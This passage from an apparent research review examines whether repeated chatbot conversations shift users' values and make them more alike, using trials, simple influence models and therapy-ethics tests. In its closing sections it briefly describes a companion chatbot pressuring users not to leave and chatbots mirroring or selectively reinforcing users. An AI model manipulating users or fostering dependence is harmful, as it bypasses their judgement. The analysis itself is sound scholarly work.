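The trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, is the best suited to studying values. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a further analysis of the trial, found that emotional support made up 43 per cent of conversations in the personal group, 10 per cent in the open-ended group and hardly any in the impersonal group. This difference in exposure came from the random assignment rather than from differences in who seeks support.

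Other trials have used chatbots designed for companionship or wellbeing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to Replika with people who played word games, and followed up with them four weeks after the study ended. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app called Flourish on students at several institutions. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. It had no control group, and three of its four authors work for the company behind Ash.

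| Trial | Comparison | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other topics, and text or voice | Loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence, problematic use |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Word games | Loneliness, self-esteem, social needs, desire to connect with people |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Control group | Positive and negative feelings, belonging, overall wellbeing |
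| Van Swearingen and colleagues | None | Life satisfaction, relationships, sleep, activity, inflated self-perception |

None of these trials lists value priorities among its main outcomes, though some of what they measured is loosely related to values. Inflated self-perception, for example, is part of a person's self-concept. Someone who spends less time with friends may have come to care less about friendship, or may have found it easier to talk to a chatbot after work. The further analysis of Fang and colleagues' trial found that AI support changed participants' preferences even when they had not chosen it, but these were apparently preferences about where to turn for support.

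The studies by Kirk, Ibrahim and DeepMind's researchers, described earlier, also concentrated on users' relationships with people or chatbots.

Fang and colleagues' design could test premise 5 with few changes. Researchers could add Schwartz's questionnaire at the start, at the end and some months later, then compare the people who discussed personal topics with those who discussed impersonal ones. If the personal group's values had moved further in a common direction, that would be the first direct evidence of slow influence from this kind of use. Researchers would still need a group without a chatbot to detect any influence that both kinds of conversation have.

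Existing trials give some idea of whether the emotional effects of these conversations last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session in which a chatbot helped people reconsider their beliefs about a break-up. A month later, distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. The gap had been larger after a week. Both groups kept improving after that, but the gap narrowed because the control group partly caught up.

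A figure for how much of a treatment's effect on distress lasts can't simply be applied to values. Most people recover from a break-up in time, so any treatment will seem to lose part of its effect as untreated people recover too. There is no comparable reason to expect people who don't use chatbots to move toward a chatbot's values.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so the long-term result is based on few of them. If relief from symptoms makes a user more receptive to a chatbot's outlook, as Frank's theory of therapy would suggest, that receptiveness may also be temporary.

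Spending more time with a chatbot doesn't seem to make a large difference either. Users of Ash who were active on more days, or for more minutes, had slightly better functioning after four weeks and felt they worked slightly better with the chatbot. But the amount of use accounted for only 0.6 to 2.2 per cent of the variation, and it may not have caused these differences, because people who feel a chatbot is helping will probably use it more.

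### How small effects could build up

A simple model shows when repeated conversations matter. Suppose each conversation moves a user by the same amount, *d*, and a share *r* of her total movement remains when the next conversation starts. She has moved by *d* after one conversation. By the next, *rd* of this is left, and the conversation adds another *d*. After *n* conversations, the total is:

Movement = d(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

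With repeated conversations, the peak just after each one approaches *d* / (1 − *r*). If 40 per cent remains from one conversation to the next, that limit is 1.67*d*, and the user comes close to it after three conversations. If 90 per cent remains, the limit is 10*d*, but the user needs 22 conversations to get nine-tenths of the way there. That user also stays near her peak between conversations, falling only to 9*d*, while a user with 40 per cent retention falls to 0.67*d*.

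The longer a user waits before the next conversation, the less of an effect remains. The table is based on the assumptions that 40 per cent of an effect remains after a month, as in the experiments with GPT-4o, and that the effect fades at a constant rate.

| Frequency of conversations | Retention until the next one | Eventual peak |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.40 | 1.67*d* |
| Weekly | 0.81 | 5*d* |
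| Twice a week | 0.90 | 10*d* |
| Daily | 0.97 | 33*d* |

With daily use, even a tiny effect could become substantial. If each conversation raised a user's score for achievement by 0.02 points on a six-point scale, an experiment with a few hundred people would be too small to detect it. Yet the table implies that a daily user's score would eventually rise by about 0.66 points, which is more than any of the immediate shifts that Rahman and colleagues found.

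However, the model's assumptions may be wrong for values. The most doubtful is the retention figure, which comes from opinions about policies. If retention is close to zero for values, as Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests, the peak stays at *d* however often the user returns. Teng and colleagues' two-week follow-up doesn't show whether changes in values last, because it measured judgements of particular acts.

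The assumption of a constant rate of fading is also doubtful, since political persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If part of each change is permanent, the total change in this model has no upper limit. If one-seventh of each change were permanent, a hundred conversations would leave a user 14*d* from where she began. This growth would have to stop eventually, because nobody can score above the top of the scale.

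A more realistic model assumes that a chatbot has less effect as the user approaches its position. Suppose each conversation closes a tenth of the remaining distance, and the user keeps 90 per cent of her total movement until the next conversation. Her movement then levels off at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 53 per cent of the original distance. The simple model, with *d* set at a tenth of the original distance, predicts that she would reach the chatbot's position. But people may become easier to influence as they come to trust a chatbot, which would make *d* larger over time.

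For influence to build up, the conversations also have to push in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to move the user either way, her typical distance from her starting point would be d / √(1 − r²), or 2.3*d* at a retention of 0.9, instead of 10*d*. This may be why people's values normally change so slowly. Most people discuss personal matters with friends and relatives all their lives, and their values would surely change faster if each conversation left a lasting trace in the same direction. But friends and relatives differ, so much of their influence may cancel out. The influence of a chatbot that raises the same considerations every time would not cancel out in this way, though friends and relatives would still influence the user.

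*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, with measurements of persuasion after each session. Researchers can use it to check whether a third conversation moves people as far as the first. But the conversations are attempts at persuasion, so they can't show how often ordinary supportive conversations push people in a common direction.

The model also helps interpret the eight-week field experiment. If the economic policy came up once a week and opinions faded at the rate assumed in the table, each hidden argument moved attitudes by only about 0.008 standard deviations. If the policy had come up every day, with the same effect each time, the total shift after eight weeks would have been about 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but noticeable. If it actually came up only once a month, each argument must have been about three times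 as effective, and daily exposure would have produced a shift of about 0.66. The small overall effect is therefore more reassuring about topics people seldom discuss than about those they discuss every day.

### Where premise 5 stands

Part of AI's influence on political opinions is known to last. Conversations with AI still had a detectable effect months later, although most of it had faded. Premise 5 remains unproven for values. The only experiment to measure value priorities after ordinary conversations found that the shift faded almost at once, and the month-long trials of personal use did not track changes in people's values.

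Someone who asks a chatbot for advice a few times a year probably experiences brief shifts in values with little lasting effect. The effect on daily users is less certain. The field experiment makes a large, rapid change in their values less likely, but a drift too small to notice after one conversation could still add up over a year if the chatbot keeps raising the same considerations. To detect this, a trial would have to last for months and include people who don't use a chatbot.

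## Whether individual changes make people's values more alike

Premise 6 is that changes in individual users' values make people's values more alike. Whether they do depends on how much each person's values change and in which direction.

### Equal shifts, convergence and divergence

Nadia scored +0.8 for achievement on Schwartz's questionnaire, and her brother scored −0.3. Suppose both now talk regularly to a chatbot that scores +1.0. Their scores could change in three ways.

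| | Nadia | Her brother | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.25 | 1.1 |
| Both rise by the same amount | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.65 | 1.1 |
| Both move halfway to the chatbot | +0.9 | +0.35 | +0.63 | 0.55 |
| Each moves further in their own direction | +1.1 | −0.6 | +0.25 | 1.7 |

Only the halfway move is homogenization. A researcher who compared averages could hardly distinguish that move from an equal shift, and would miss the divergence altogether. The results of the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were closest to an equal shift, since participants moved in a common direction without detectably converging on the same ranking of values.

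Changes in spread are also harder to detect than changes in averages. Rahman and colleagues had 50 people in each group, but researchers who measured values only once, after the conversations, would need about 700 in each to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in the standard deviation.

### A simple model of the spread

Suppose each session moves a person a fraction *k* of the remaining distance to the adviser's value, and that *k* is 0.2:

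New score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × adviser's score

If everyone has the same adviser, the last term is the same for all of them, and the gap between any two people shrinks to 80 per cent of its size with each session. Nadia and her brother start 1.1 points apart and are 0.12 apart after ten sessions. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so its share left after *n* sessions is:

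(1 − k)²ⁿ = 0.8²⁰ = 0.012, or about 1 per cent

Therapists differ from one another, which preserves some of the spread. If clients see therapists assigned without regard to their values, and *V* is the therapists' variance as a multiple of the clients', the share left is:

(1 − k)²ⁿ + [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]² × V

With therapists as varied as their clients (*V* = 1), this comes to 81 per cent after ten sessions. By then each client's score is 11 per cent their own and 89 per cent their therapist's. The clients' values have changed as much as the chatbot users' have, but toward those of different therapists. The spread is lowest after three sessions, at 50 per cent, because each client's score is then about an equal average of their own and their therapist's, and such averages vary less than individual scores do.

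A chatbot that partly mirrors its users also preserves some of the differences between their values. If it always expresses a value halfway between its own and the user's, each session moves the user only a tenth of the way to the chatbot's own value. If it mirrors users completely, their values don't change, and if it exaggerates their values, they grow further apart.

| Adviser | Variance left after ten sessions | Standard deviation left |
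|---|---|---|
| One chatbot with fixed values | 1% | 11% |
| One chatbot that mirrors users halfway | 12% | 35% |
| One chatbot that mirrors users fully | 100% | 100% |
| One chatbot that exaggerates each user's distance from the average by half | 673% | 259% |
| Different therapists, as varied as clients | 81% | 90% |

The figure for *k* is only illustrative, and no experiment supports one as high as 0.2 for changes in values. With *k* at 0.05, 36 per cent of the variance remains after ten sessions with the chatbot whose values are fixed. The model also leaves out the fading of changes between sessions and every other influence on a person. If users kept only 40 per cent of their total movement from one session to the next, the variance would never fall below about half its original level, even with *k* at 0.2.

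The assumption that users of one chatbot get much the same replies is more realistic. Rahman and colleagues compared the replies that a chatbot gave different people about the same dilemma, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.88 to 0.90 among the replies and 0.49 to 0.56 among the people's own messages.

How far chatbots mirror users' values is less certain than how far they mirror users' verdicts. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that chatbots that adapt too readily to users may erode the diversity of viewpoints and reinforce what users already think. These effects are different, because each user may hear fewer views that differ from her own while the population stays just as divided.

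Mirroring could still make people more alike within groups. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), an AI ethicist suggests that personalised chatbots lead users with similar personalities and chat histories to the same conclusions. If 60 per cent of the variance in a value lay between such groups, complete convergence within each group would remove the other 40 per cent and leave the groups more sharply separated. The essay relies on transcripts that worried users emailed to its author, so this remains a conjecture.

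### Self-concepts after nine minutes with GPT-4o

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether people who talk to the same chatbot become more alike. They asked 92 American adults to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on twelve good traits, such as generous and loyal, and eight bad ones, such as stingy and jealous. The participants then talked to GPT-4o for about nine minutes and rated themselves again. Half chose a conversation topic from a list of personal ones, such as what they were most grateful for, and the other half chose from impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

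The researchers gave GPT-4o no particular personality. To measure its traits, they had it complete the same scale 100 times and averaged the answers.

| Average difference per trait (out of 100) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between participants and the chatbot, personal topics | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| Between participants and the chatbot, impersonal topics | 22.7 | 21.9 |
| Between any two participants, personal topics | 26.6 | 25.3 |

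After personal conversations, participants saw themselves as more like the chatbot and more like one another. The change after impersonal conversations was not significant, but the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026). Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts toward the chatbot. In the personal group, 72 per cent said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

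Participants moved toward the chatbot by the equivalent of a *k* of about 0.085, and the differences between participants fell by less, about 5 per cent. Even these figures may be too high, because both changes have other explanations.

One possible explanation is that a pleasant chat made people think better of themselves. GPT-4o described itself in very flattering terms, so anyone whose self-image improved would usually have moved closer to it. Across all 92 participants, average self-ratings fell on all eight bad traits and rose on eight of the twelve good ones. Four of the good traits offer a better test, because participants had clearly rated themselves above the chatbot on these at the start, so an improved self-image would have moved them further from it. They moved down toward the chatbot on two, affectionate and loyal, and further away from it on the other two, generous and organised.

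Another possible explanation is measurement error. The spread of scores shrinks if people answer more consistently the second time, and Izuma and Kakinuma showed in 2025 that repeated ratings become more alike for this reason even when nobody has a conversation. Regression to the mean alone wouldn't reduce the spread in a group not selected for extreme scores, because other participants move away from the mean.

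Izuma and Kakinuma were criticising an experiment on conversations between people, and Li and colleagues later followed that experiment's design. In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025) responded by adding a control group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation in between. Their self-views also converged, but the self-views of people who had talked to each other converged more, by 0.28 standard deviations after one conversation. Conversation therefore seems to cause some convergence beyond the artefact.

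Li and colleagues had no such control group. Their impersonal group partly makes up for this in measuring movement toward the chatbot, since both groups rated themselves twice. But they tested only the personal group for growing similarity among participants, so greater consistency could explain that result entirely. The test also treated the 46 participants as 1,035 independent pairs, although each person belonged to 45 of them, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. With 46 independent observations, an effect of the same size would be barely significant.

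Another reason for doubt is that Li and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' initial distance from the chatbot and how far they moved. In the model, people get closer together because those who start further from the chatbot move further. However, a sample of 92 could easily have missed a modest relation.

The experiment also used an older model and measured self-concepts, not values, and the researchers did not follow up with participants later. At most, it shows that one personal conversation with a chatbot may briefly make people describe themselves in slightly more similar terms. Talking with another person may have the same effect, since Welker and colleagues found that a single conversation moved participants toward the typical self-view.

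### Opinions after talking to one of six models

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the largest direct test of spread, concerns political opinions. In it, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the proposals for about ten minutes, while the rest talked about travel.

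The researchers compared the results with those of four deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss the same proposals in small groups and question experts. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations with AI. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations with AI.

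The rise in the spread of opinions was not clearly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so it's unsafe to conclude that the chatbots drove people apart. But there is no sign that they made opinions more alike, even though 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The average opinion also tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. A study of averages alone would be misleading here, because opinions moved in a common direction without becoming less varied.

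One possible reason for the contrast is that people in the polls heard from neighbours who disagreed with them, while each chatbot user had a private conversation and could steer it. Opinions on ranked-choice voting are also quite different from values, and a single conversation is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

### More similar stories, essays and ideas

There is much stronger evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike than that it makes their values more alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, described in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), some writers received story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated their stories as more novel and useful than stories written without AI, particularly when the writers were among the least creative, but the stories also resembled one another more. Padmakumar and He found less varied content when people wrote with a model trained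 to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas than people who used another creativity tool.

According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay did. The study compared people's essays with a model's and didn't measure whether using the model changed anyone.

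All these studies measured the similarity of texts. Two people who accept the same plot suggestion will write similar stories, but they may later write quite different ones without it. People can also reuse a chatbot's words without their texts becoming more alike, as Rahman and colleagues' participants did, because each drew on a different conversation.

A study of chess comes closer to showing a change in the people themselves, because players presumably have to remember what they learned from AI when they play their next game. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, but the variety of strategies on the platform fell as they converged on similar openings. However, chess has better and worse moves, so good teaching should make players more alike, whereas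 people have no comparable reason to all rank achievement and loyalty in the same order.

The loss of variety also depends on how people use AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the story experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI personas. It concludes that the loss may come from giving everyone the same AI with the same setup, rather than from AI itself. This fits the model above, where varied advisers preserve most of the spread. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) objects that earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, tools and users.

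The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models standardise perspectives and reasoning as well as style, but acknowledges that much is still unknown. The argument is weakest when it moves from style to values, because people can adopt a chatbot's phrases and use them to defend opposing priorities.

### The lock-in hypothesis

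Chatbots learn from what people write and prefer, and people learn from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench popular beliefs and values until the alternatives disappear. They present a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes observations of their own and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed from all the users' estimates. The users take the AI for an independent source, although its estimate already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI learns from the result, and the double counting continues. If *N* is the number of users plus the AI, the group becomes confident of a false answer when

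(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's estimate, λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with a billion users, but only if λ₁ stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI averages its users' views, λ₁ is 1 divided by the number of users, and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, which is doubtful when the question is how much achievement should matter.

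In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with differing opinions on a question, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", also a language model, which had seen all their opinions. On all four questions, the copies' opinions ended up close together near one extreme. But the researchers had instructed the copies to update their opinions according to how much they trusted the authority, and the copies had no friends, newspapers or experiences of their own to influence them.

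*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation with a different result. An AI instructed to be neutral pulled groups of like-minded people away from extreme opinions. An AI personalised to the user had the strongest effect on opinions. Whether a simulated population becomes extreme or moderate evidently depends on how its designers set up the AI and the group.

The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over time, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the WildChat site switched to a newer version of a model.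 When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after such switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

They call this evidence preliminary. People may have used the new versions for different tasks, and the measure records which concepts people mention, not their opinions of those concepts. It would count two users as similar even if one argued for abortion and the other against it, and would count a single user as varied for asking about abortion and then about prayer.

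If users do converge, retraining the chatbot would affect which values they converge on more than how fast they converge. In the model of spread, the gap between two users of the same chatbot shrinks by the same proportion in each session whatever value the chatbot expresses, as long as it expresses the same one to both. A chatbot that keeps learning from its users would stay near the majority's values, and people with unusual values would change most.

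### Therapists' own values, other influences and competing chatbots

The contrast between one chatbot and many therapists assumes that therapists' values vary as much as their clients', but they may vary less. The Society of Clinical Psychology's article describes political and religious conservatives as "vastly underrepresented" in the mental health professions. If the standard deviation of therapists' values were half that of their clients', ten sessions in the model would leave 21 per cent of the variance in clients' values instead of 81 per cent. Therapy would then make clients' values much more alike, though still less so than a single chatbot with fixed values would.

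Researchers could measure how much therapists' values vary. Van Hoy, Rzeszutek and colleagues had 2,915 therapists in twelve European countries complete Schwartz's revised values questionnaire for *Burnout among psychotherapists*. Comparing the spread of the therapists' answers with that of other adults in the same countries would give a realistic figure for *V*.

A second objection is that parents, friends, jobs and churches also influence people's values, and do so differently for each person. This is a good reason to expect much less convergence than the model predicts. The objection is weaker for people who confide mostly in a chatbot, but they are a minority, so it still applies to most of the population.

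Chatbots could make their users' values more alike while making the whole population's values more varied. Suppose a fifth of the population, typical of the rest at first, converged completely on a chatbot's value while everyone else stayed the same. If the chatbot's value were at the population's average, 80 per cent of the original variance would remain. If it were one standard deviation from the average, 96 per cent would remain. At one and a half standard deviations, the variance would rise to 116 per cent of its original level, because the users would form a cluster far from most other people.

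Competition between companies preserves variety in users' values only if the companies' chatbots hold different values. In the model, if users are divided equally between two chatbots whose values are one standard deviation apart, 21 per cent of the variance in users' values remains after ten sessions. If the chatbots are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, 2 per cent remains, hardly more than with a single chatbot. The six AI models in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues came from six companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, and had strikingly similar effects on opinions. A choice of chatbots may therefore preserve less variety than one would expect from the number of brands, unless people choose chatbots that share their values.

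### Verdict on premise 6

Premise 6 is unproven for values. The experiments have not shown that users keep moving toward one fixed point, with those furthest away moving most. Such movement would necessarily make them more alike. The large test of opinions found no loss of variety, and the small fall in the spread of self-concepts may be an artefact of people rating themselves twice.

Chatbots do make people's writing more alike, but that is poor evidence about what people care about when they aren't using one. We could learn more from a month-long trial with several hundred people in each group than from any of these studies, if it compared the spread of values, not just the average, between people who used the same chatbot, people who used chatbots with deliberately different values, and people who used none.

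## When influence on values is acceptable, and what safeguards exist

Changing someone's values can be acceptable. A client who learns to put her own safety ahead of keeping the peace at home may have benefited, even if she got the idea from her therapist. Therapists have long debated how to tell acceptable influence from overstepping, and much of their thinking also applies to chatbots.

### Whether therapists should state their values

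In 1980 the American psychologist Allen Bergin argued that therapy cannot be value-free, because setting a goal for treatment requires deciding what would be good for the client. He wanted therapists to state their values openly. He also pointed out that secular humanism prevailed in the universities that trained therapists, while many of their clients believed in God, so therapists who left their values unstated would tend to influence clients toward secular humanism.

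Bergin presented his own values as hypotheses that research could test. According to the psychologist Richards, one hypothesis was that clients would become less disturbed if therapists encouraged them to forgive their parents. Another was that infidelity has harmful consequences for relationships and within the person. A therapist who accepted the first hypothesis might have urged Marta to forgive her father once more, whereas the imaginary chatbot told her to decide what behaviour she would accept. Research could show which advice relieves more distress, but it could not determine how much Marta owes her father.

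Albert Ellis, an American psychotherapist and atheist, replied that devout religious belief was linked to emotional disturbance. He and Bergin both judged religion by its effects on mental health but reached opposite conclusions.

A 1988 survey by Jensen and Bergin found that therapists disagree less than this quarrel suggests. The 425 American professionals who answered largely agreed on "mental health values", such as taking responsibility for one's actions, having a sense of worth, and being honest with other people. They agreed much less about religion and sex. But agreement among therapists is weak evidence that a value is part of mental health, because people with similar training and social backgrounds may also share prejudices. Higher recovery rates among people who hold the value, including those from communities that don't prize it, would be better evidence.

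Tjeltveit relied on a similar distinction in a 1986 paper on the ethics of value conversion. People who start therapy have in effect agreed to be helped toward mental health, so a therapist may try to change values closely tied to it. They have not agreed to be given a new religion, politics or moral code. The distinction works well for clear cases, but many values that come up in therapy belong to both groups. For example, many therapists see independence from one's parents as a sign of health, while some families see it as a moral failing.

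### Four tests of acceptable influence

People in this debate repeatedly ask whether the client consented to the influence, whether it serves the client's goals, whether the client can inspect the reasons for it, and whether the client is free to refuse.

Consent is easiest to obtain when the therapist's values are part of the service. Barnett and Teehan (2022), in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, give the example of a faith-based therapist who describes the approach on a website and again before treatment begins. Most therapists can't be so specific, because neither they nor their clients know which subjects will come up. Gnaulati, in *The Therapist as Ethicist*, points out that the usual standards of consent come from medicine, where a doctor can describe a procedure and its risks in advance. A client who wants to "feel more in control" can only learn what a therapist offers by trying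 it. Therapists therefore have to ask again for consent to influence clients' values as new subjects arise. Professional bodies in the United States and Britain require informed consent to therapy, but according to *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* they leave therapists considerable latitude over what to tell clients.

The second test rules out changes that don't serve the client's goals. If Nadia asks a counsellor for help with the job offer, he may reasonably ask why achievement matters so much to her, but he shouldn't question her churchgoing unless she brings it up. But a client's goals can't justify everything. The counsellor Thompson described men who wanted help to become successful at seducing women, and concluded that this was not a proper interest for a therapist. A therapist can also change a client's goals and then use the new ones as justification,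 so the test should count only goals the client would have recognised at the start or has since had a real chance to reconsider.

A client can inspect a reason only if the therapist gives it. If the therapist says, "You've slept badly before every visit to your father," Marta can check that against her memory. She can't do this when the therapist influences her by asking interested questions about some things she says and only nodding at others. The therapist may not be aware of this pattern either, as the recordings of Carl Rogers suggest, so this third test is the hardest for a well-meaning therapist to pass.

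A client is free to refuse if she can disagree without losing the therapist's help or goodwill. Temerlin and Temerlin (1986) studied therapists whose practices had turned into something like cults, and described 27 techniques by which these therapists made clients more dependent, isolated them from other people, weakened their critical thinking or discouraged them from ending therapy. Refusal is also risky for people whom a court has sent to counselling, since the counsellor may have to report that they did not cooperate. Therapists therefore have reason to be especially restrained in influencing these clients' values.

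### Persuasion, manipulation and imposition

These tests help distinguish three kinds of influence. Persuasion means giving the client reasons and leaving her free to reject them. Manipulation means bypassing her judgement, by concealing what the therapist is doing or by exploiting a weakness. Imposition means using the therapist's position to make her worse off if she disagrees, and it may be entirely open.

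If Nadia's counsellor thinks she should stay with her partner, he could persuade her by pointing out that she has described every earlier promotion as a disappointment. He would be manipulating her if he kept returning to her fear of being alone because he knew it would make her stay. He would be imposing his values if he told her he couldn't go on working with someone who put her career first.

The textbook *Becoming a Helper* distinguishes exposing values, which means letting a client know what one believes, from imposing them. Barnett and Teehan point out that a therapist who wears a wedding ring or a crucifix discloses something without demanding anything. They contrast this with a student counsellor who insisted on her right to tell gay clients that being gay is immoral, and whose graduate programme dismissed her. She was open about her values, so Bergin's remedy would not have helped.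 A gay client who wanted help with something else would have heard this opinion from someone whose professional role gave it extra weight.

Selective reinforcement that the therapist doesn't notice fits none of the three descriptions well. Nobody intends it, so "manipulation" seems too harsh, but the client can't inspect it any more than she could a deliberate trick. It is sensible to look for it without waiting for proof of bad intent, for instance by having a colleague review recordings.

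### Self-respect, divorce and religious faith

Whether influence is acceptable depends on more than the value a therapist encourages. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the therapist encourages | A more acceptable case | A less acceptable case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-respect | A client wants to stop despising herself, and they examine her reasons for doing so | A client values modesty, and the therapist treats it as a symptom |
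| Divorce | A client asks for an opinion, and the therapist gives one with reasons and doubts | The therapist dwells on the husband's faults for months without stating a view |
| Weaker religious commitment | A client wants help with a fear of damnation that keeps her awake | A client comes about insomnia, and the therapist treats her prayers as avoidance |

Therapists agree that self-respect is a mental health value, but the therapist in the less acceptable case still fails the test of relevance. That therapist may also be the least likely to notice the failure, because colleagues would approve.

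The tests cover only the client, but in a divorce her husband and children also have a great deal at stake, and they are not in the room. They also depend on having time to deliberate. According to research cited by Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023), therapists who see a risk of harm tend to act on their own values and bypass the client's autonomy. Most people would want a therapist to do this if the husband is violent.

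Religious commitments call for particular care because a client who loses her faith may also lose her congregation, and she can't simply decide to believe again. The thesis *Anti-religious bias in psychotherapy* concludes that conservative Christians' fear of losing their faith in therapy appears to be well founded. The evidence is too weak for this conclusion because researchers have rarely tracked clients' faith through treatment. But even without proof that such losses are common, a therapist can ask a client whether she wants to discuss her religion.

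### What professional codes require

The American Counseling Association is revising its *ACA Code of Ethics* and planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026. Under the draft, counsellors must be aware of their own values and "avoid imposing" them. They must also seek training where they are at risk of doing so, especially if their values conflict with a client's goals or are discriminatory. The draft describes informed consent as an ongoing part of counselling. Its list of what counsellors must explain includes their approach and qualifications, but doesn't specifically mention their values.

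The draft also forbids counsellors from referring a client elsewhere solely because of the counsellor's own values. The rule follows court cases in which counsellors or trainees declined on religious grounds to counsel gay clients. It protects clients from rejection, but may leave some with a counsellor who disapproves of them. The draft relies on training and supervision to address this.

American psychologists have more discretion. Barnett and Teehan found no equivalent rule on referral in the American Psychological Association's code. They consider it arguable that a therapist who can't keep a personal conviction out of the treatment is not competent to give it, in which case a referral might be more respectful. They advise therapists to disclose possible conflicts of values as early as feasible, which goes further than the counsellors' draft. Some American states allow professionals to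 turn clients away for religious or moral reasons.

None of these rules binds a chatbot or its developer. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), from NBCC, the American board that certifies counsellors, indicates that the revised code will mostly leave AI to separate guidelines. Those guidelines would govern how counsellors use AI, but most people who confide in a chatbot have no counsellor.

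### The four tests applied to chatbots

Chatbots do worst on consent. Someone who started using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and later asked it about her marriage never had a first session where anyone explained the service. She can try the chatbot before relying on it, as Gnaulati recommends for therapy, but trying it won't reveal a slow change in her priorities. Most of the participants whose self-concepts moved toward GPT-4o's didn't notice the change.

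The test of relevance is easier for a chatbot to pass than for a therapist, who can keep returning to a favourite topic for months. A chatbot mostly answers what it is asked, and the user can change the subject at any time. It can still fail the test through what it adds to an answer. When Tom asked whether to keep visiting his father, for example, the reply also brought up protecting his own peace.

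A chatbot's reasons are in writing, so a user can reread them or show them to a friend. But she can't see what the chatbot left out, or whether it gives everybody the same considerations. To check what it emphasizes, she would need to compare its replies to many people, which only the developer and a few researchers can do. Users can also be wrong about why they hold a view, as many were after reading ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem.

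Users can easily refuse a chatbot's advice, since it won't be hurt and they can close the window. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to impose values on them, except where an app threatens the loss of a relationship the user has come to need. A companion character that says it will be heartbroken if the user leaves is using one of the cult therapists' methods. Users can also become dependent and isolated when an app isn't designed to make them so. In the DeepMind trial, some participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice after only five conversations.

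A chatbot could pass all four tests with every user and still make people more alike. If it gives a million people the same good reason to set boundaries with their parents, each of them may be glad of the advice, but family life becomes less varied. Developers need to consider this effect, even though a therapist with thirty clients does not.

### Whether a neutral helper is possible or useful

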